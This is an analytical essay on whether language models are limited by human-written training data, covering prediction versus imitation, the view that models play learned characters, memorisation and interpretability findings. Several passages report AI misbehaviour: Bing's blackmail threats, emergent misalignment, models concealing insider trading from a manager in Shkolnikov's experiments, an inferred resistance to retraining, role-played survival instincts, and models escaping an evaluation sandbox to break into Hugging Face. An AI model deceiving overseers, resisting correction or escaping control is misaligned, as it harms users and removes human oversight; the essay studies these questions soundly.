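In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can demand more than writing it did, and so rejects the common assumption that a model trained on human text can't become cleverer than the people who wrote it. His example is a list, which probably exists somewhere on the internet, in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can write a line by picking two primes, say 89 and 97, and multiplying them. A system predicting the line sees 8,633 first and must work out which primes produced it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that for very large primes this is far beyond anything GPT models can do. Ordinary text has the same feature in milder forms. A scientist runs an experiment before reporting the result, but the model must predict the result without running it. Similarly,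 an essayist may spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict as it goes.

An online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the idea to reasoning. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a student asks an experienced physicist a question. She thinks in silence before answering, and someone posts the transcript. To predict her answer, a model has to predict how she will understand the question, what she knows and how she will apply it. The supplement concludes that a model that can predict a new answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as she can.

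Everything depends on that "if". Training penalises a model for failing to predict the physicist, but a penalty for failure doesn't ensure success. The loss also treats every token alike, and most of the words in her answer require no physics. Suppose the answer is 100 tokens long and only two of them depend on getting the physics right. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.105. A model that does equally well on 98 tokens but gives the two crucial ones a probability of only 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.149:

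$$\frac{98 \times 0.105 + 2 \times 2.303}{100} \approx 0.149$$

The difference, 0.044, is all that this text contributes to teaching the model physics. Though small, it means that training still favours a model that has learned the physics, and nothing in the formula makes this stop at human level. But a model can become very good at prediction on average without learning the part that people care about.

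*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes two experiments in which people and models guessed the next token of ordinary web text. The people did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large. Yudkowsky calls this task, which GPT models are trained on, harder than being a human. Yet GPT-2 couldn't reliably complete "Three plus five equals" when Bender and Koller tried it. We can learn little from a system's success at a task with no upper limit until we know which parts of the task it has mastered.

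The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in a reply to Yudkowsky's post. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game harder, in a sense, than proving Fermat's last theorem. Winning a third of the time doesn't show that a player can break it. Jan Kulveit, who also replied, stressed that models and people both have limited resources and must use them where they help most. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but that is no evidence that they can. Kulveit still called it clearly true that the task has no limit, and Christiano expected models to become much smarter than humans if training went far enough.

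Christiano also asked whether a model reasons well in order to predict what a person would say, or reasons well *by* predicting what a person would say. The loss function doesn't determine which. In the second case, a model asked to forecast how a news story will end could produce the steps a thoughtful person would write down and reach its answer that way. Its ability would then come from copying people, as the objector says, but it would be no less useful, because the copied steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when a person takes them.

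The argument would fail if a model could predict a physicist without sharing her expertise. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page of the supplement, describes an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a particular bar will say without getting drunk herself. Her case doesn't show that a model can predict talk about physics without doing any, because being drunk would make her predictions worse, whereas a model that keeps getting new physics questions right needs some method that yields right answers. The argument gives a reason to credit a successful predictor with the skills its success depends on, but not with the physicist's feelings, motives or character.

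### When a system's origin is good evidence

Teachers are often right to consider where a student's answers came from. If a teacher learns that a student with full marks had seen the exam paper beforehand, the teacher can no longer take the marks as evidence that she knows the subject. Millière and Buckner use a similar example, a student who finds the answer key online, to explain why researchers worry about test questions appearing in a model's training data.

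Some invented numbers show what the discovery does. Suppose the teacher starts out thinking it equally likely that the student has or hasn't learned the material. A student who has learned it passes 90% of the time, and one who hasn't passes 5% of the time. After a pass, the probability that she has learned it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95$$

If the student saw the exam paper beforehand, she would have had a 0.9 chance of passing whether or not she knew the subject. That 0.9 replaces the 0.05 chance of passing without knowing it, so the probability that she knows it falls back to 0.5. The teacher has lost a reason to think she knows the subject but hasn't gained a reason to think she doesn't, and could find out by giving her a new exam.

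A system's origin can be evidence of how it produced a particular performance, but it is a fallacy to treat the origin as proof of a limit. If a student saw the exam paper beforehand, that offers another explanation for her correct answers and predicts that she will do badly on different questions. The fact that she learned everything from textbooks does neither, because it is equally true of the best student in the class. Saying that a model was trained on human text is usually like the remark about textbooks. It applies to all the model's successes and failures, so it can't explain why the model succeeds at one task and fails at another. An objector needs more specific evidence, such as the passage the model copied or a sharp drop in performance when the names and numbers are changed.

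Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that she memorised the answers, and similar failures should lower our confidence in a model. But failures can have other causes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller models often made the same mistake. In people, carelessness explains the error better than an inability to read. Grzankowski and colleagues consider the argument from such failures alongside the attempt to debunk a model's apparent mind by giving a different causal account of its behaviour. They find both challenges powerful but neither decisive.

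### Abilities still need their own evidence

Defenders of the irrelevance view sometimes move from "this doesn't show that models lack understanding" to "models understand". In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject arguments that start from low-level computational details, which they call the "Just an X" fallacy. They also hold that sophisticated language models have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, because showing that an argument against a conclusion is bad doesn't show that the conclusion is true. Grzankowski and colleagues make a much weaker claim. They think people may sometimes attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to models, as long as these terms carry no heavy assumptions about the mind, and they urge more caution about consciousness.

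A high-level description can mislead as easily as a low-level one. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, repeats an old warning about "wishful mnemonics", the flattering names that researchers give to what their programs do. People naturally say that a program is "reading" documents when it extracts information from them, and may then assume without checking that it does something close to what human readers do. Describing the program as "reading" or as "predicting tokens" does not establish whether it comprehends the text.

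*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) takes a much harder line, arguing that no number of high benchmark scores could ever justify a causal claim about cognition. This goes too far if it means that behaviour is never evidence, since we have little other evidence about how other people think. The paper is right that a score alone doesn't show what process produced it, and Millière and Buckner agree that researchers must also study how models handle information internally. The abstract of their more recent survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), still describes an intense debate between people who credit models with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching. Someone deciding whether to let a model edit a company's accounts can often leave that debate open, because the model's accuracy record on similar work is more useful.

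A blackmail threat isn't harmless just because a model learned it from fiction. But to judge the danger, we also need separate evidence of how often a model would try blackmail in ordinary use and whether it could send the message.

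## The view that models act out characters learned from text

Many kinds of people write text, so a model that predicts text well has to reproduce many kinds of speaker. A trial transcript contains a judge and a nervous witness, and a forum thread contains people arguing with each other. On the role-play view, this ability to produce characters explains most of what an AI assistant does. Pretraining teaches the model many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. People who accept this view reach opposite conclusions about danger. Some discount an assistant's apparent motives because they belong only to the character. Others think those motives are the best guide to what the system will do next.

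### From simulators to the Assistant

"Simulators", a September 2022 online essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, gave the view much of its vocabulary. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, and compared the simulator to a law of physics, which can govern creatures with opposite aims without sharing any of them. Likewise, a text predictor could produce a character with almost any goal while having no goal of its own.

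Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this idea to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by placing a hidden description of a helpful assistant and a sample conversation before the user's first message. The model continues this text, and the most plausible continuation is what someone who fits the description would say. But the user's conversation also becomes part of the description and can override the original. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened blackmail and declared its love to a user in February 2023. Novels and screenplays contain many rejected lovers and rogue machines, and a conversation that starts to resemble one of those plots makes the model more likely to play the matching character.

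"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser, because an actor in a scripted play knows the part in advance and the model does not. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. The chatbot gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without having picked an object, and fewer objects fit as the game goes on. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. In the same way, the model keeps many possible characters open, and each new line rules some of them out.

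The account also gives a way to tell kinds of falsehood apart without assuming that the model has beliefs. A model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup may say that France are the champions, because it is playing an honest person whose information is out of date. It will give much the same answer each time, whereas a model that is making something up will give different answers. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent with any one buyer, but its lies will depend on what the buyer knows. It should lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so an investigator can expose it by playing both buyers.

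Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models. They thought the effect of reinforcement learning on their account was unclear, and that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down. In *The Persona Selection Model*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah extend the account to post-trained models, though they claim no originality for the general idea. In their example, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. The model has him write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, it needs to represent what David knows and wants. Marks and colleagues argue that the model represents the Assistant in much the same way, and that post-training changes the Assistant's traits.

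### Evidence that training selects a character

If this view is right, a model should learn from a training example both the behaviour it contains and what sort of character would behave that way. Researchers have found several effects of this kind. A model they fine-tuned to insert security flaws into code began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect they call emergent misalignment. When they used the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the broader change disappeared. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

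These explanations came after the results, which makes them less convincing than predictions would be. If the first model had remained friendly, a supporter of the account could have explained that too, by pointing out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. One answer is that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness, because the model inserted flaws that nobody had asked for. The bird names are better evidence, since hardly anyone uses them today and it is hard to see how the account could have explained the opposite result.

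Some of the behavioural evidence for this view is odd. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving its goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The test is good evidence that the model took the paperclip goal from such writing. It does little to show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers' phrase already said that it did.

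Researchers have also found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. The models misbehaved more when the researchers strengthened this feature and less when they weakened it. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a type of character that the model already represented.

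*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. The direction also exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. In one exchange, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was given a role and asked whether it was a large language model. It replied that it was, but that it was also an engineer. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it answered, "No, I am not a large language model."

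Researchers have found some features in finished assistants that come from post-training rather than pretraining, although these made up less than 1% of the total in one study. Marks and colleagues warn that the features a model reuses may be easier to interpret than the ones it learns from scratch. If so, the available evidence makes their account look better supported than it is.

### What might lie behind the character

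Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the system might also have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities and don't choose among them.

At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. Any goals in the output belong to the character, so someone who fully understood the Assistant would rarely be surprised by the system. At the other end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own aims. There could also be a second humanlike character who plays the Assistant and sometimes distorts the part, much as an actor who wanted a raise might have Hamlet argue for higher pay. The danger might also come from the plot, since a model could continue a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt, even though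 the assistant has no such plan at the start.

A fifth possibility, the "router", is easier to connect with ordinary training. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and he would truthfully say he didn't know. In that case the system would deceive its users even though neither character lied, and a careful study of Alice's honesty would miss the deception.

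Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters learned from text to account for most of a model's goal-directed behaviour. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing a character is a simple way to do what post-training rewards. Both reasons could weaken as reinforcement learning grows. Networks that started from random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a human character to copy. Marks and colleagues hadn't found their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded a lot, but they call this an intuition and think it could change.

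### Discounting motives that belong to the part

A reader who wants to discount an alarming result can argue that the motive belonged to the role and not to the system. Shkolnikov (2026) gives the most careful version of this argument in a preprint, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He defines deceit as misrepresenting information that the system has, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. He points out that other behaviour can easily look like deceit. For example, a program could toss one coin to determine whether it will trade on inside information and another to determine whether it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it would announce that it will make the trade and hide it, although nothing in the program favours hiding anything.

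Shkolnikov names four mistakes that researchers can make about such behaviour. One, which he calls deferred commitment, is treating a model's later report of a choice as proof that it had made the choice earlier. To test for it, he gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a version of the guessing game in which the prompt told the model to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". At that point the transcript, and therefore the model's state, was the same in every run, so no run could contain a secret of its own. When Shkolnikov later asked for the secret, the answers were spread across the ten options. When he instead wrote a particular choice into the model's context and labelled it secret, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. The models could therefore retain a choice once they had one, but a change in a model's answer between questions doesn't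 show that it has dropped an earlier choice.

Selection misattribution means assuming that a model preferred whatever it wrote. The software that chooses each token often does so partly at random, so a false answer can come out even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. So the mistake is possible, but how much it matters depends heavily on the sampling settings. Random sampling would be a weak explanation if a model gave the same false answer in almost every run.

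Utility misattribution means treating a model's preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the preference comes partly from the benefit of misleading someone. To examine this, Shkolnikov adapted a well-known stock-trading test. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has received a confidential tip about a merger and bought shares. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In some versions Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial can't fool her. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did.

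This is direct evidence that the chance of misleading Amy affected the answer. Shkolnikov cautions that wording had a large effect that the averages do not show. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded ones. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose the gains, so the models were not simply pursuing the goal that came with the role. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably register which answer would cost money.

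His last category, emergence misattribution, is the most closely tied to role-play. It means concluding from a model's deceptive behaviour that the model came up with the deception itself. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person who is given a misleading script and told to read it in a certain situation. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. For a language model, the script might come from the prompt or from training text. In his test, some prompts gave Alpha only a reason to hide the tip, while others also gave it a tactic, which was to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Large gaps remained when the models could reason first.

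The test shows that a motive had much less effect than explicit instructions. As Shkolnikov acknowledges, it doesn't show that models can't work out a deceptive strategy for themselves, and any strategy the prompt didn't supply could have come from pretraining. His comparison to a person reading a script doesn't fully fit his results, because such a person says the same thing whether or not the listener already knows the truth, while the models' answers depended on what Amy knew. A defender could reply that the models had learned a more flexible script from human writing, but a script that adjusts to what each listener knows is hard to distinguish from skill at deceiving people.

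Shkolnikov says that "functional deceit", meaning behaviour that misleads people to some advantage, can still be harmful despite the distinction, and he observes that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. He concludes that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself. That is a reason to be careful about calling a model a schemer, but it doesn't justify dismissing the harm.

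### Using the character to forecast conduct

Marks and colleagues start from the same idea. They conclude that if the Assistant's traits largely determine what the system does, knowing those traits should help people predict its behaviour in new situations. For example, they infer from the Assistant's dislike of harmful requests that it will also resist being retrained to comply with them. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the dislike is real in any deeper sense.

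The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose developers want a model to keep its hidden instructions confidential. They could reward it for saying either that it doesn't know its instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues expect rewarding it to make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. They also favour giving models better examples to draw on, and cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse.

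Shanahan and colleagues think there is "no-one at home" in a chatbot that says it wants to survive, which they find somewhat reassuring. But they warn that a system role-playing a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real human facing a severe threat. Once a system can send email, post on social media or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real effects. A user who has sent real money to a role-played fraudster will find little comfort in learning that it was only a role. Predicting what such a character would try to protect requires knowing what it takes itself to be. It might defend the servers it runs on, the program that serves all its users, or only the present conversation. It would act differently in each case, so even its mistaken ideas about itself would affect what it does.

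The discounting and forecasting readings can both be correct, because they concern different questions. An objective may come entirely from a prompt or a film script and still guide an agent's actions for the next hour. Knowing its source helps in estimating how often it will appear, and may allow a developer to remove it.

Forecasts based on character also have weaknesses. A model with advanced mathematical ability may state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Attackers can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, although no sensible person would become more cooperative after reading one. Marks and colleagues interpret such cases as failed attempts to portray the Assistant, and compare the gibberish to getting a story's author drunk. This may be true, but it is hard to say what would count against the account if humanlike behaviour confirms it and strange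 behaviour is treated as a failed performance. Berger and Dung (2026) object more broadly in *Mask or Mind?*, a work in progress, that there are many role-play views, that researchers apply them inconsistently, and that it is unclear what each one predicts.

### How far a model resembles an actor

The claim that a model is only playing a part is reassuring to the extent that a deployed system resembles an actor in two ways. An actor who plays a poisoner keeps her own wishes and objections to killing people while she performs. The theatre also limits what her performance can do, because the poison is a prop and the play ends.

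Shanahan and colleagues describe a base model as "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice beneath the characters it plays. Marks and colleagues looked for signs of such a voice by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. The model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, which would be strange behavior if there were a person behind the characters.

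Yet some of the Assistant's preferences also appear when the model is writing another speaker's words. In another test, a user promises to flip a coin to decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's task. If it lands heads, Claude must work out a probability with dice, and if it lands tails, Claude must help poison a city's water supply. The text stops in the middle of the user's turn, just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, Claude generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model usually gave each result a probability of around 50%. This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters, or that the model has learned to predict that stories will turn out as the Assistant would like.

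A model may also still use the Assistant when it plays someone else. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model, in each role, then judged whether it had written various summaries. In the more distinctive roles, its answers depended more on whether the character predicted the text better than the Assistant would than on whether the character found the text easy to predict. G. also tried 22 other characters as the standard of comparison, and none accounted for the answers as well across these roles. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

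When a user asks an assistant to play a villain, the Assistant may be something like the actor, and its objections to real harm may still hold. This doesn't help if the Assistant itself is misbehaving, since nobody has shown that there is a better-behaved performer behind it. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses whether the Assistant is a role in the same sense as John F. Kennedy would be. A model can portray Kennedy inaccurately because he was a real person, whereas the Assistant has arguably only ever been what the model makes of it. In that case, there is no separate self that could disown the Assistant's actions. If there is a hidden performer, its aims are unknown, which would be a reason for more concern.

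The comparison with a play fits even less well at the end, because an agent's actions can have effects that outlast the conversation. An actor can talk about poison without there being any in the glass, but when an agent writes a command to delete a file, the surrounding software carries it out, and the file stays deleted after the conversation ends. The character itself may not last as long. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of a particular conversation, so on his view the character may last no longer than that memory does. It is also unclear how well an agent keeps track of its own part during a long task. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that, after post-training, models can recognise text they are producing themselves, but left open how this works when their words are mixed with large amounts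 of text from documents and tools.

Developers can run an agent in an isolated test environment, which serves as a kind of stage. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their intended isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov regards this as strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of malicious agency, because the prompt set the objective and the surrounding software kept calling the models until an external stopping condition was met.

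## Whether human-written data limits what a system can do

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of what current models can do, whatever character they were playing, but it doesn't show how far abilities that start from human writing can develop. If a model only recalled text, it couldn't solve any problem whose answer nobody had written down. A model that learned the methods behind the text could solve new problems, but perhaps never better than the best people it learned from.

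### Books that models have memorised

Some models do store long passages of their training text. Researchers led by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens at each stop, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens exactly:

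$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

Even a model that gave each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90% would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model's probability of reproducing it was at least 0.1%. To check this threshold, they ran the same test on books published after the training data cutoff for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In one of these books, no passage reached even a ten-trillionth of one per cent, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

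Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Researchers prompted it with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", and it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter.

The same model had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. On average it had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used for training. Most models had not memorised most of the 200 books, although Cooper and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. How much a model memorises also depends on how its developers train it. Pythia 12B, a smaller model that also trained on Books3, had memorised hardly any of *Harry Potter*.

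Some of a model's outputs repeat its training data word for word, and researchers can check which ones. But a test for exact copying would miss an argument that the model had stored and paraphrased. To find out whether a model can also work out answers for itself, researchers need problems whose answers it can't have stored, or a way to see how it reaches its answers.

### Rules that researchers have found inside networks

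The clearest case is a very small network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37, because the total passes 113 and starts again. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

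At first the network memorised answers, and it soon got all the training questions right but still did badly on the unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Memorised answers can't explain this, because the network had never received the answers to those pairs.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method from its parameters. It turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock face, and adds the angles using the standard formulas for sines and cosines. Leaving out the weights on the terms, its score for each possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ is

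$$\sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With only one clock, neighbouring answers would score nearly the same, because adjacent hours are only about three degrees apart. The network uses five clocks that run at different speeds, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

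The network learned the rule gradually while it still relied on memorised answers. Its performance improved suddenly later, as a penalty on large parameters removed those answers. Without this kind of penalty, the network never switched from memorised answers to the rule. The same training examples could therefore lead the network either to memorise answers or to learn a general method, depending on how the researchers trained it.

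Multiplication on the same kind of clock looked much messier inside a network, and earlier researchers doubted that it followed a simple rule. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the mathematical tool used to analyze the network, which suits addition but not multiplication. A better tool shows that the network uses a simple method. It converts multiplication into addition with a form of logarithm, as people once did with slide rules. So failing to find a rule inside a network is only weak evidence that the network hasn't learned one.

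Arithmetic is unusually tidy, so an example in which the training text describes a situation is also useful. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Each transcript listed only the squares where the players placed their discs, and nobody gave the model the rules or told it that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers then trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that began with one particular opening move, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

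To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a similar probe on an untrained model. Because a probe can pick up information that a model never uses, the researchers also changed the internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They found that such changes could control which moves the model predicted.

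*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. A list of moves is pure form in Bender and Koller's sense, yet these models recovered the situation it described. A critic can reply that an Othello board, with 64 squares and fixed rules, is far simpler than an island with coconuts and bears.

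*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model trained on ordinary text, reaches some of its answers. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other determines from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the total ends in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

The second path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use. The model uses this table far outside arithmetic exercises. For example, the part of the network that handles 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 activity with activity for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to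 1998. This result is hard to explain if the model was only recalling a citation, though it had probably seen many citations to *Polymer*.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method that schools teach, in which you add the ones and carry the 1. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned separately how to do them. Its calculation was therefore not an imitation, even though its explanation was.

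Researchers also studied how Claude writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude ended the next line with "rabbit". Activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted a different planned word, and Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that a model trained to predict one token at a time can plan several words ahead.

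These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in only about half of the poems. They also found that Claude used both reasoning and recall to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It worked out Texas first and then Austin, but a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed. For most of what a large model does, nobody yet knows how much recall and reasoning each contribute.

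### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A model can also predict very well without finding the simplest rule behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the paths of planets. Kepler had described the shapes of planetary orbits, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. The researchers wanted to know whether their model had learned Newton's law or only something like Kepler's description.

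Its predictions of the orbits were very accurate. The researchers then trained it further on a few examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. If the model had learned to predict orbits using Newton's law, these examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces. Instead, its predictions followed a law of force that made no physical sense.

This failure is a strong reason not to infer from a model's accurate predictions that it has learned a deep rule. But human writing can't have caused the failure, because the model learned from the paths of planets, which contain the information needed to work out the forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear. It looks for the reason in the model's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns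 over others.

One plausible reason Othello-GPT did better is that its task left less room for shortcuts. A model that loses track of the board will soon predict illegal moves, whereas a model can predict a smooth orbit very closely without representing any forces. If this is right, whether a model learns the underlying rule depends partly on whether it can predict accurately without it.

Step-by-step reasoning can fail in a similar way. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, suspected that these steps mostly follow patterns from training. They trained models from scratch in an artificial environment, so they knew exactly what the training data contained, and then varied the type of task, its length and the format of the question. The reasoning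 broke down when test questions fell outside the range of problems the models had trained on, and Zhao and colleagues call it "a brittle mirage" in those conditions.

This supports a specific version of the training-data objection, that a model may write convincing steps for an unfamiliar problem and still get it wrong. It is harder to say which problems are unfamiliar to a leading commercial model, because it has trained on trillions of tokens and few people outside the company know what they contain. A question that looks strange to a user may resemble thousands of training examples, while a familiar puzzle with a small change may not. The experiment can't be used to predict where such a model will fail, but it is a good reason to test the model on the actual work it will do.

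A model's failure on a harder problem doesn't show that it wasn't reasoning on easier ones. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models failed on larger versions of logic puzzles, and concluded that the models do not really think. Keller and Eisenmann object that this treats an ability as something a system either has completely or lacks completely, whereas human abilities vary by degree. They also point to a growing number of studies which find that language models generalise beyond their training data. A model that can solve a puzzle with five pieces but not one with ten has a limited ability, and the limit matters to someone who needs to solve the larger puzzle.

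### How a model can outplay its teachers

A model that has learned general rules might still play chess no better than the people whose games it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training separate models on games from the website Lichess between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from written game records. Their training included neither the board nor the rules, and it did not reward good moves.

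The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player they had learned from. This happened only when the researchers changed how the models chose their moves. A model gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature, $T$, determines how strongly the software favours the most probable ones. In the usual formula, the new probability of move $i$ is

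$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here is an invented illustration. Suppose weak players in a certain position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that copies them perfectly will assign the same probabilities. At $T=1$ it plays the best move 40% of the time, just as they do. At $T=0.5$, the software squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

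$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.22} \approx 73\%$$

At $T=0.25$ the figure is 98%. The model has learned nothing new about chess between the first case and the last. It has in effect taken a vote among the players and followed the majority. (The paper's own proofs use a slightly different formula, but in both versions the most popular move wins as the temperature approaches zero.)

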